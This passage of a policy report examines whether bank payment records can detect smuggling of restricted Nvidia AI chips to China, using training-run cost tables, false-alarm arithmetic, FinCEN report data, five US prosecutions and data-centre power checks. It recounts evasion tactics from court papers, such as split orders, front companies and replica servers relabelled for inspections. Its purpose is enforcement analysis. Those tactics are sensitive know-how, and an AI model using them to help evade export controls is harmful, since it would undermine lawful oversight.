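Covert buyers may pay more than these figures suggest. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a market report from a Chinese price-reporting firm, gives a quote of 3.4 million yuan (about $486,000 at seven yuan to the dollar) for an H100 server in China. The Hao Global price and Rahman's multiplier imply about $300,000 for a server with eight H100s. If the Chinese server also has eight chips, the quote is about 60% higher, and at that price servers for the 90-day run would cost almost $2 billion instead of $1.2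 billion. SMM warns that one quote does not establish a market price, and part of the gap may come from price rises since Hao Global placed its orders in 2024 and 2025.

### How the bill changes with the limit

The proposals for an international agreement set very different limits on the size of a training run. Cost rises in proportion to FLOP, so a run that uses a hundredth of the computation costs about a hundredth as much.

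| Size of run | H100s for 90 days | Price of the chips | Rent at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | $7.4 million | $1.9 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | $74 million | $19 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | $735 million | $190 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | $7.4 billion | $1.9 billion |

Financial monitoring is best suited to enforcing the highest limits on computing power. A hidden run of 10^27 FLOP would require billions of dollars, which few organisations can raise without lenders or investors noticing. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, but a medium-sized company could rent the computing power for a run of that size from its ordinary budget. They would also monitor runs above 10^22 FLOP. Renting the computing power for a run at that threshold costs about $19,000, which is too little for a bank to pick out the payment by its amount. Their other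 threshold for monitoring is a cluster of sixteen H100s, which contains about $370,000 worth of chips.

### How much lawful trade there is

Nvidia's data-centre business took in $89.0 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to Nvidia's *Quarterly Results* (2026). Nvidia reported $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October. The later figure is almost $1.2 billion a day, so the $735 million of H100s in the example equals about fifteen hours of data-centre sales.

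More than half of this money comes from companies that a bank could easily recognise. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports $60.1 billion from hyperscale customers, the technology companies that run the largest data centres. A covert buyer would have to hide among the smaller cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses that account for the remaining $47.5 billion. Their spending nearly tripled in a year, from about $16 billion. Many of these customers must be buying much more than before, and some are probably buying AI chips for the first time. Sudden jumps in a customer's payments, which banks normally treat as a warning sign, are therefore common in this market.

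Lawful payments for Nvidia's chips add up to more than Nvidia's revenue, because several buyers often pay for the same chip in turn. A server maker pays Nvidia, a reseller pays the server maker, and the final customer pays the reseller. A bank may handle one of these payments without seeing the others.

A payment from China for older chips can be legal. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in the quarter to October, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings*. The Hopper generation includes the H100 and H200. A bank can't tell from the amount of a payment whether that particular sale had a licence.

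A large purchase can also be split into smaller payments. Hao Global's $55.6 million order began with a deposit of $1.5 million, and The Wire China reports that the company and its supplier, Lenovo, agreed to split the order into three transactions. A buyer would need thirteen or fourteen orders of that size to obtain 32,000 chips, and could divide them among several companies and banks. Each bank would then see a series of payments that look normal for an electronics trader.

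Renting computing power costs less in total than buying it, but may attract more attention from the seller. Nebius earned $574.9 million from its AI cloud in the second quarter of 2026, so a customer spending $190 million in 90 days would have accounted for about a third of that. Nebius would almost certainly notice such a customer, but its bank might see nothing unusual about a fast-growing cloud company receiving large payments.

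Banks therefore have to consider a payment's size together with the customer's usual business and other warning signs. How well this works depends on how often those signs also appear in legitimate trade.

### The false-alarm problem

Suppose banks handle 10,000 large payments for AI chips, and 1% of them are illicit. A test flags 80% of the illicit payments and 5% of the lawful ones. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

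| | Illicit payments | Lawful payments | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payments | 100 | 9,900 | – |
| Flagged by one test | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Flagged by both of two independent tests | 64 | 25 | 72% |

The test is quite accurate, but about six out of seven flags are false alarms because lawful payments are so much more common than illicit ones. If banks add a second, equally accurate test and investigate only the payments that both tests flag, 72% of those payments are illicit, but banks miss 36 illicit payments rather than 20. If they investigate every payment that either test flags, they catch 96 illicit payments but wrongly flag about 965 lawful ones, so only 9% of the flags are correct.

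The accuracy of the flags depends heavily on how common smuggling is. If one payment in a thousand is illicit, fewer than 2% of the payments flagged by one test are illicit, compared with 20% of those flagged by two. If one payment in ten is illicit, the figures rise to 64% and 97%. Banks can therefore get better results by testing groups in which smuggling is more likely, such as new trading companies in countries that smugglers are known to send chips through, instead of screening all chip purchases.

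The 72% figure is also correct only if the two tests are independent. Among lawful payments, those that fail the first test must be no more likely than others to fail the second, and the same must be true among illicit payments. The red flags that banks use are seldom independent, because several can have the same innocent cause. For example, an honest trading company founded six months ago in Singapore may have no website, no history of buying chips and a logistics firm as its delivery address. These are three red flags, but the company raises all of them because it is a new trading company. A bank that counted them as three separate pieces of evidence would greatly overestimate the chance of smuggling.

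Suppose the second test mostly repeats the first, so that half of the lawful payments that fail the first test (instead of one in twenty) also fail the second, as do 90% of the illicit ones. Then 72 illicit payments and about 248 lawful ones would fail both tests. Only 23% of the payments that fail both would be illicit, so the second test would add little.

Similarly, a smuggler who sets up a convincing website will probably also prepare plausible contracts and a suitable delivery address, so a payment that passes one test is likely to pass the next. Adding more tests of the same kind therefore does little to catch careful smugglers.

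A second test is more useful to a bank if it relies on different information from the first. If the bank first checks the company's age and ownership, it could then check whether the buyer has a data centre with enough power for the chips. An honest new company may fail the first test, but an honest buyer of 3,000 AI chips needs somewhere to run or resell them. Registered banks can also share information with other registered institutions under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act to identify money laundering or terrorist activity. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts more than 65,480 suspicious activity reports (SARs) that mention such sharing.

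False alarms would be less of a problem in the chip trade than in most areas of financial crime, because there are fewer payments to examine. If Nvidia's customers outside the hyperscale group paid their $47.5 billion in instalments of $5 million, they would make 9,500 payments a quarter, close to the 10,000 in the illustration. The single test would then produce about 2,200 flags a year. Specialists could investigate that many, and the effort might well be worthwhile if one flag in seven were a real case involving $5 million worth of restricted chips. The honest companies behind the other six would face questions, delays and sometimes closed accounts.

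### What happens to real reports

Any reports on chip purchases would enter a very large database. Financial institutions filed 4.8 million SARs, or about 13,000 a day, in the US fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Even if banks reported all 2,200 flags in the example, those reports would make up less than 0.05% of the total. They would add little work for FinCEN, but an investigator would still have to find them among the rest.

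FinCEN publishes figures on how many investigations involve SARs, but not on the share of SARs that investigators use. The criminal investigation division of the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, had at least one Bank Secrecy Act report on file about the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases it opened in fiscal 2025. These reports include SARs and others, such as those on cash transactions above $10,000. Only 11.7% of the division's investigations began with such a report, and 89.3% of those began with a SAR, so roughly one investigation in ten started because a financial institution had reported a suspicion.

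If chip cases follow the same pattern, payment records will more often help investigators who already have a suspect than lead them to a new one. But tax crime differs from smuggling, and the tax authority has far more financial information of its own than BIS does.

Figures from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) suggest that any one agency needs only a small part of the database. According to FinCEN, about 20,000 SARs from fiscal 2025, or 0.4% of the year's total, named subjects of investigation in five FBI programmes covering complex financial crime, terrorism, drugs, public corruption and transnational organised crime. The other 99.6% may still be useful, because another 463 agencies can search the database, an old report may become valuable years later, and FinCEN's list of programmes has no entry for export-control cases.

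In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 users of the database, 90% said that the data had helped them identify new leads. FinCEN cautions that the response rate was low and that it did not check whether those who answered were typical. Satisfied users may have been more likely to reply.

### Reports on exports to Russia

The best public evidence on reports of suspected export-control evasion comes from FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data*, which examines the controls against Russia. Between 28 June 2022 and 12 July 2023, financial institutions filed 333 reports that used the key term from the joint alerts by FinCEN and BIS. The reports described almost $1 billion in suspicious activity, an average of about $3 million each. A $5 million order for AI servers would not stand out among them by size.

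Banks and credit unions filed 96% of these reports. In most cases the transaction details did not specify the goods. The filers worked out the customer's industry from their own checks and public sources, and some also had invoices or shipping papers. Most of the companies they identified had links to the electronics industry, so banks can connect payments with a type of trade even when they cannot identify the product. They would need more information to tell an AI server from other electronics.

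Some payments attracted attention because the payer changed. One American manufacturer of parts for moving fluids received payments from Russia until October 2022, then from a company in Central Asia. A bank could suspect that the new payer was buying for the old one even if the goods and amounts looked normal. A bank could look for the same pattern in chip sales by checking whether a new buyer in another country appears soon after an existing customer loses access.

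According to FinCEN, the reports led BIS to open new investigations, supported existing ones, and contributed to seizures of goods and additions to the Entity List. This is stronger evidence than the survey because it concerns export enforcement and includes specific results. But FinCEN does not say how many of the 333 reports contributed, so the share of false alarms is unknown. The transactions went back as far as April 2016, so some reports must have reached investigators long after the goods had arrived.

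FinCEN could do the same analysis for FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT, the term that covers suspected export evasion outside the Russian cases. The two trend analyses it lists for fiscal 2025 cover fentanyl and Chinese money-laundering networks, not export controls. Without a published count, outsiders cannot tell how often banks use the term or whether any of the reports concern AI chips.

### What a larger set of tagged reports can show

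FinCEN's *Human Smuggling* (2026), published in August, better shows what such a count could reveal. FinCEN collected 67,540 reports from 2023 to 2025 in which the filer had used a key term for human smuggling or ticked the box for it. These reports described more than $4.9 billion in suspicious activity. With that many reports, FinCEN could follow changes over time, rank countries and cities, compare types of institution and count the red flags that filers mentioned.

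The number of reports fell by 62% between 2024 and 2025, from 29,266 to 11,018. Illegal crossings of the border with Mexico also fell, and were 93% lower in May 2025 than a year before. The reports therefore seem to have roughly followed a real change in smuggling. A similar series for AI chips could show whether suspicious payments from Malaysia decline after the November 2026 licence requirement, and whether they increase in countries the rule does not cover.

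FinCEN also found that money services businesses, such as money-transfer companies, filed 97% of the reports. Banks and credit unions filed only 3%, but the banks' reports accounted for 61% of the money. The median report from a money services business involved only $3,560, so filers must have relied on signs other than the amount. The most common sign was the lack of a verifiable family connection between sender and recipient, mentioned in 38,683 reports. BIS could use counts like these to learn which of its red flags banks use for chip purchases.

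The 67,540 reports do not show which flags are accurate, because FinCEN does not compare them with the outcomes of investigations. A sign that appears in half of them may be an excellent clue or a frequent source of false alarms. In nearly 7% of the reports from money services businesses, the business reported that the customer had admitted paying to have a friend or relative smuggled. The others were based on inference.

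The habits of a few large filers can also distort the counts. Three companies filed 86% of the reports from money services businesses, and many filers used similar wording. Two red flags, indifference to fees and payments to unusual places, each appear in exactly 15,706 reports. The match may come from a standard phrase that mentions both, or from a mistake in the table. If it comes from a standard phrase, the two flags are a single sign, and treating them as independent evidence would repeat the error in the false-alarm example.

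FinCEN warns that the dollar totals may contain duplicates, typing errors, payments that never went through and legal transactions. A chip dataset would have the same faults and would probably be much smaller. One mistyped amount could noticeably change the total for 333 reports, though it would hardly affect an analysis of 67,540. FinCEN could reduce the problem by introducing a separate key term for AI chips and checking each report by hand, and BIS could then record which reports led to a confirmed violation.

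## What did payment records show in the chip-smuggling prosecutions?

No one has published a count of bank reports about AI chips, so criminal cases are the best public evidence of what chip payments reveal. Between August 2025 and October 2026, American prosecutors announced at least five smuggling cases in which they described the payments as well as the goods. A company and its owner pleaded guilty in one of them. Most of the other accounts come from criminal complaints, which rest on an investigator's sworn statement, and indictments, which a grand jury approves, and neither kind of document proves guilt.

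In each case, at least one payment looks suspicious in hindsight. Such payments help prosecutors, but they help detect smuggling only if somebody notices them before investigators have a suspect. What first alerted the investigators therefore matters.

### ALX Solutions

Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang ran ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, that opened shortly after the United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips in October 2022. Prosecutors accuse them of using the company to send tens of millions of dollars' worth of restricted chips to China until July 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*.

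Investigators reviewed export records, business records and company websites. They found at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders and other shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but no payments from the companies that supposedly received the goods. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024.

The payments to ALX match one of Morrison Foerster's warning signs, a payer who is neither the end user nor the consignee. ALX's bank knew that a young electronics company was receiving money from Hong Kong and China, which is common in lawful trade, but it could not see where the goods were going without the shipping papers. Customs officials could look up the consignees but not the payers. The mismatch appears only when payment and shipping records are compared, the kind of check that Wasil and colleagues proposed.

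*US Cracks Down On Illegal AI Chip Exports*, a report on the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, describes another clue that did not come from payment records. In 2023 ALX reportedly gave the server maker Supermicro an invoice for more than $28.4 million that named a customer in Singapore. An American official later found that the customer did not exist at the stated address. If that is correct, a visit to the address could have exposed the scheme without any bank records.

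The Justice Department did not say in its announcement what first alerted investigators. They may have started with the payments or examined them after noticing a suspicious shipment. By the time the department announced the arrests in August 2025, investigators also had the defendants' phones, which contained messages about sending chips through Malaysia.

In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips, according to *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026). The defendant may have been Geng or Yang, since the same prosecutors' office had charged both.

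### Janford Realtor

According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, and used it as a front for buying AI chips. The company never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors also charged Jing Chen and Brian Raymond, whose Alabama electronics company allegedly supplied the chips. Raymond is the founder of Bitworks, according to OODA Loop's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China*.

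Prosecutors allege that the group received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. Between October 2024 and January 2025, it exported 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Investigators stopped two further exports, one of 50 H200s and the other of ten supercomputers containing H100s.

The sum fits a purchase of this size. In another case, BIS agent Tyler Fox's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) valued 85 A100s at about $663,000, or $7,800 each. At that price, the 400 chips would cost about $3.1 million. Janford's payments would not have stood out by size among the bank reports on suspected exports to Russia, which averaged about as much.

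The payments could have stood out because the goods did not fit the buyer's business, which is one of the red flags in the 2023 notice. The incoming money alone would not have shown this. People abroad buy houses in Florida, so a property company there has an innocent reason to receive money from China. The outgoing payments were stranger. Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that Janford paid Raymond $2 million. A bank that saw a property company pass foreign money to an electronics dealer would have had reason to ask questions, even without an invoice that mentioned chips.

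Ho faces nine counts of money laundering and Raymond seven, and all four defendants face a count of conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors normally tie each laundering count to a particular transfer, so they need bank records to prove it, whether or not those records helped start the case.

The Justice Department did not explain what started this investigation either. Investigators knew enough to stop the third and fourth exports, but the first two had already reached China. Police arrested the defendants in November 2025, and the charges remain allegations.

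### Hao Global and Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to Click2Houston, prosecutors called this the first conviction in an AI-chip diversion case. The company had been dormant since 2014. In October 2024 it became active again and began ordering H100 and H200 chips, 7,032 in all.

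Reports seem to conflict on where the money came from. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that "originated" in China. Click2Houston reports transfers totaling the same amount from companies in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia and China.

The Justice Department's and Click2Houston's accounts can both be true if the department was describing where the money began and Click2Houston was describing the companies that sent it on to Texas. The news site CyberScoop reports that Hsu received payment from Chinese sources through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. Click2Houston also reports that the money often passed through several countries.

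Fox's affidavit, which supports a charge against another suspect, fits this explanation. Fox does not name Hao Global, but he describes a Houston company that bought the same kinds of chips in the same months. The company received at least $1.5 million directly from a logistics company in Hong Kong and other money indirectly from Chinese companies, for example through front companies. The $1.5 million equals the deposit on Hao Global's $55.6 million order, although Fox does not connect the two.

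If a Thai company sent one of the transfers, Hao Global's bank would have seen a payment from Thailand, and it would have needed the Thai account's records to learn that the money had started in China. Even without those records, the bank had reasons for suspicion. Hao Global had done no business for ten years, then received more than $50 million from several countries within about eight months, and the addresses it gave were vacant office suites. An ordinary customer review had a better chance of working here than in the other four cases. The public accounts do not show whether the bank reported anything.

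The payments were also much smaller than the orders. Hao Global agreed to buy chips worth $160.8 million but received only about a third of that sum. According to Click2Houston, about $50 million in technology reached China before the authorities stopped roughly another $100 million. A bank adding up the transfers could have roughly estimated what the company had already bought, but not what it still planned to buy.

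The known leads came from the goods. In February 2025, according to CyberScoop, BIS investigators seized a shipment of chips in Atlanta with paperwork that misdescribed it. On 10 May, a representative of an American logistics company told agents about 14 pallets in a New Jersey warehouse and 26 more on the way. Fox does not say whether the company came forward or the agents approached it. Two days later, an undercover agent watched two men at the warehouse covering Nvidia labels with labels for an apparently nonexistent brand. Agents then took away equipment worth about $30 million.

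According to Fox, the people waiting for the chips thought that the undercover agent had stolen them, and one offered him $1 million for their return. On 27 May this person reported wiring the money to a bank account that the government had set up in Houston. An American company was supposed to make the payment, and the agent was to supply a fictitious invoice. A bank that questioned the transfer would probably have seen an ordinary domestic payment with a plausible explanation.

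After BIS detained the goods, the suspects discussed which company to present as the seller. According to a planning document dated 6 June, naming a certain Singapore company might lead BIS to retrieve the company's records from SWIFT. The alternative was a Colorado company, described there as a shell that could not withstand close scrutiny. The suspects considered building it a simple website and planned to fill in the missing contracts and invoices.

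Benlin Yuan, who ran a Virginia subsidiary of a Chinese technology company, understood that BIS wanted an invoice and proof of payment. He warned that the dates would be wrong if his company now claimed to be the customer. Someone can write an invoice afterward, but the banks on both sides keep their own records of who paid and when. Investigators can therefore use payment records to test a cover story, even if the payments attracted no attention at the time.

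Missing records can also be useful. Agents investigated another Colorado company, which the export filings named as the party behind shipments to Canada. They found a shared office where nobody had heard of the company, and they found no valid bank account for it. Without an account, it is hard to explain how customers would pay a company that supposedly sells AI hardware.

The court scheduled Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026. Agents arrested Yuan in November 2025 and Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, a few days later. Prosecutors accuse both of conspiring with the Hong Kong logistics company.

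### Zheng, Kelly and English

In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, an American who claimed to represent a Thai company, ordered 750 servers from a California hardware company for about $170 million. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, 600 of them contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate stating that the servers would not go to China. Prosecutors allege that he, Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong planned to send them there through Thailand.

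In January 2024 English transferred more than $20 million to the seller, about 12% of the price. The seller's bank could see a large payment to a hardware company, which was normal for that customer. A payment from an American intermediary might have seemed odd because the stated buyer was in Thailand, but the bank would have needed the order papers to notice. If English paid from an American account, the payment would have looked domestic.

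The seller had those papers and could ask about them. During a compliance review, English asked the seller to copy Zheng and Kelly into an email exchange. The seller replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai company on the list. In February the chip manufacturer tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the purchase did not go ahead. In April English tried to order another 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company, but that deal also failed.

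*'Do Not Mention China'* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the complaint credits tips to law enforcement from Nvidia and Supermicro. This is the only one of the five cases in which the source of the original tip has been publicly identified. Nvidia told the trade publication CRN that the would-be buyers had failed its checks and received no chips from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). Nvidia has an interest in advertising its checks, but the Justice Department's account supports the claim for these orders.

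The tips did not lead to quick arrests. Prosecutors filed the complaints in March 2026, more than two years after the $20 million payment. By then, investigators had obtained text messages in which the three allegedly discussed chip prices in China and told each other not to mention the country.

### Greg Lui and Earthmade

The most recent case involves the most money. A grand jury indicted Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California, on 29 September 2026, and authorities arrested him two days later. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of AI servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026). He faces one count each of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. He has not been convicted.

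According to press accounts of the indictment, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024 (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) gives the same total. Neither article specifies that the money was wired, though sums this large usually are. The payments cover a little under 60% of the alleged value of the goods. The rest may have come from other payers or at other times.

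Lui allegedly bought 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each, and shipped them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. That price is close to the earlier estimate of $300,000 for a server with eight H100s, so a bank that knew the price and quantity would have found nothing unusual. According to the Los Angeles Times, one of Lui's alleged partners later emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China.

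The payments to Earthmade did not show the mismatch that prosecutors found at ALX. The servers officially went to Malaysia, and the money came from Malaysia. A bank that checked only whether the countries matched would have cleared the payments. To find them suspicious, it would have had to ask why two shipping companies were paying an average of almost $18 million a month for computers. Logistics firms often handle such goods but seldom need that many servers themselves. The 2023 notice warns about deliveries to logistics firms, and in this case they also supplied the money.

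The indictment cites bank records and emails, but neither Kovar nor the Los Angeles Times reports what first drew attention to Lui. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that Nvidia responded to the arrest by saying its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions, but Nvidia did not claim to have reported Lui.

### What started the investigations

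| Case | Goods | Payments | Main warning sign | First known lead | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars' worth | Numerous payments from Hong Kong and China, one of $1 million | The consignees did not pay | Not disclosed | Two people charged in August 2025; a sentence of June 2026 may belong to this case |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s exported; ten supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | More than $3.89 million from China | Chips did not fit a property company | Not disclosed | Four people charged in November 2025 |
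| Hao Global | $160.8 million ordered; about $50 million reached China | More than $50 million from China, partly through South-East Asia | A dormant company suddenly received large sums | A misdescribed shipment, then a logistics company's information | Company and owner pleaded guilty in October 2025; two others charged |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | About $170 million ordered; none delivered | More than $20 million paid in advance | An intermediary paid for a Thai buyer | Reported tips from Nvidia and Supermicro | Three people charged in March 2026 |
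| Lui and Earthmade | More than $300 million | More than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies | Shipping companies paid for servers | Not reported | One person indicted in September 2026 |

No public account describes a bank starting an investigation. The known leads came from people who dealt with the goods or from shipping papers, which banks seldom see.

Payment records served as evidence in several of the cases. At ALX they pointed to the real customers, and in the Janford case they support money-laundering charges. Investigators can also use them to find more suspects, because whoever funded one front company may have funded others.

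In most of these cases, the charges came long after the payments. Nineteen months passed between the $1 million payment to ALX and the arrests, and nearly two years between Earthmade's last listed payments and the indictment. Investigators may work in secret long before anyone is charged, so these delays don't show how long the payments went unnoticed. Even so, most of Lui's alleged servers would have been running in China for a year or more by his arrest.

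An automatic comparison of payments with export records might have worked faster. The export records already exist in electronic form. Fox explains that exporters or their agents must file a declaration for every shipment worth $2,500 or more, and for any shipment that needs a licence. A search for exporters that never receive money from their declared consignees would probably have flagged ALX, but it might have missed Earthmade, whose money came from the country where the goods officially went. It would also flag honest companies whose customers pay through a parent company or a financing firm, so investigators would still have to examine each match.

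### Why court papers do not settle the question

Suspicious activity reports (SARs) are confidential, so prosecutors would not normally reveal that one had started a case. They can name a company that gave them a tip, as they reportedly did with Nvidia and Supermicro. If a SAR leads them to an account, they can obtain the underlying bank records and cite those instead. An indictment that cites bank records, like Lui's, may therefore look the same whether a SAR started the case or investigators requested the records later.

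Affidavits are also selective. Fox notes that his is meant only to show probable cause and does not contain everything he knows. In announcing the first four cases, the Justice Department credited BIS, the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and the Defense Criminal Investigative Service in various combinations. It did not credit FinCEN, but any of these agencies could have received a report from FinCEN.

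Five cases would be too few to show how often bank reports start chip-smuggling investigations, even if every trigger were public. Bank Secrecy Act reports started 11.7% of the tax authority's criminal investigations in fiscal 2025. If the same rate applied to chip smuggling and each case were independent, the chance that none of the five began this way would be 0.883^5, or about 54%, so finding none would be quite compatible with that rate. If bank reports started half of the investigations, the chance would be about 3%, so finding none would be hard to reconcile with that higher rate. But the public accounts identify an early lead in only two cases, so even the higher rate remains possible.

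The larger gap is undetected smuggling. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* cites a Bloomberg report that American officials think more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors have been smuggled into China. The five cases account for a small part of that. Lui's $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers at the price of his 27-server order, or roughly 8,500 chips if each server held eight. The $50 million in technology that reached China through Hao Global would add about 2,200 chips, and Janford's exports another 400. Leaving aside ALX, the total is about 11,000. The separate charges over $2.5 billion in Supermicro servers sold to the Thai company OBON could account for tens of thousands more. Both this estimate and the officials' are rough.

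Undetected schemes probably differ from the ones that prosecutors found. A buyer with an established business, a plausible delivery address and money from the expected country is less likely to appear in court papers than a property company that buys chips. Banks that base their checks on these five cases may become good at catching careless smugglers and still miss more careful ones.

BIS could publish the share of its AI-chip investigations that began with a bank's report, as the tax authority does for its own cases. That would answer part of the question without exposing any individual report.

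## Can purchases be checked against data-centre capacity and loans?

Earthmade's payments and shipping papers both pointed to Malaysia. A careful smuggler can arrange this with a few cooperative companies, but a data centre is harder to fake. Servers that stay in Malaysia need a building, a large power supply and financing. If a company has bought $2.5 billion worth of servers and has nowhere to run them, that is better evidence of diversion than the payments alone.

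### From dollars to megawatts

The check has four steps:

1. Divide the spending on servers by the price per chip, including the chip's share of the server. The earlier estimate of $300,000 for a server with eight H100s gives $37,500.
2. Multiply the number of chips by the power that each one needs. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate works out at 1 kilowatt per H100. Newer chips draw more, so the examples below assume 1.5 kilowatts.
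3. Compare the result with the capacity that the buyer owns or leases.
4. Compare the cost of the servers with the money that the buyer could have raised from its owners, lenders and customers.

On these assumptions, $1 billion buys about 26,700 chips, which need 40 megawatts. The power needed depends on the chip model. PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat paid around $100 million for 32 server racks with 2,300 Blackwell chips, or about $43,500 per chip. At that price, $1 billion buys chips that need 34 megawatts. If all the chips were H100s at $37,500 each, they would need 27 megawatts.

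An estimate based only on the total price could therefore be off by a third or more. That would be accurate enough to expose a buyer with almost no data-centre capacity, but not one that runs most of its servers and diverts a fifth of them. An invoice listing the hardware models would reduce the error.

Floor space is a weaker test than power supply. Indosat's racks held about 72 chips each, so 26,700 chips would fill only about 370 racks. A smuggler can rent a warehouse big enough for that many racks and fill it with crates, but an ordinary warehouse doesn't have a 40-megawatt power supply.

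### The Supermicro case

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a much larger alleged scheme than Lui's. A South-East Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the end user. Prosecutors allege that a logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. They don't name the buyer or the manufacturer, but AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) identifies the manufacturer as Supermicro and cites a Bloomberg report that the buyer was OBON, a Bangkok company linked to Thailand's national AI initiative.

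At $37,500 each, $2.5 billion would buy about 67,000 chips, which need 100 megawatts. American officials cite the same figure, according to Engadget, and say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON did not have that much data-centre space. All of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of working AI data centres. Even at 1 kilowatt per chip, OBON would have needed 67 megawatts, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact power assumed per chip.

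Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Those servers would contain about 13,600 chips and need 20 megawatts of power. Prosecutors give no total for the whole period, although press reports often treat the full $2.5 billion as smuggled.

Nvidia rejects the officials' argument. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity, not a "red flag". The spokesperson also said that servers are "financeable assets" that help a start-up raise capital and get data-centre space.

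Data centres take years to build, and a new company may have to order servers before its site is ready, so the check should include capacity that the buyer has leased or begun to build. Planned growth is a weaker reason for taking delivery of servers than for ordering them, because servers lose value every month that they stand idle. A buyer that keeps taking deliveries without a site therefore needs a convincing explanation. If it borrowed against the servers, its lender should know where they are.

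The case also shows how an inspection can fail. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators set out thousands of non-working replicas for an audit by the manufacturer, Supermicro, in August 2025. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, the broker Ting-Wei Sun and others allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto replicas.

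Running 2,107 servers with eight chips each would draw about 25 megawatts, while replicas would draw no power. Real servers in storage also draw no power, so a reading at the warehouse would not have shown whether the servers were real. An inspector could still have asked where the buyer planned to install them and called the data centre's owner to confirm.

The seller's own checks are also less reliable when an insider helps the buyer. One of the accused, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded Supermicro. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that the buyer supplied one in every 20 dollars Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025. A landlord or lender would have had less reason to protect those sales.

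On 12 November 2026, Sun signed an agreement to plead guilty to four counts. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, is still at large. The indictment charges no company. Bloomberg also reported that some of the servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies any business ties with Supermicro or OBON.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that became one of Nvidia's largest customers in South-East Asia. Unlike OBON, it leases data-centre space. Malaysia's trade ministry describes Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, as a tenant at data centres in the country, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). Checking Megaspeed's purchases therefore requires comparing how many chips it received with how much space it has.

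Both numbers are uncertain. NDTV, relaying a Financial Times investigation, reports that Speedmatrix imported $4.6 billion of hardware from one American server maker between December 2024 and December 2025. At the rates used above, that hardware would contain about 123,000 chips and need 184 megawatts. But *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics, cites Bloomberg for a total of at least $4.6 billion for Megaspeed and all its affiliates from 2023 to November 2025. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* gives $4.8 billion for June 2024 to February 2026. Commercial trade databases can miss shipments, which may explain why such different periods have such similar totals.

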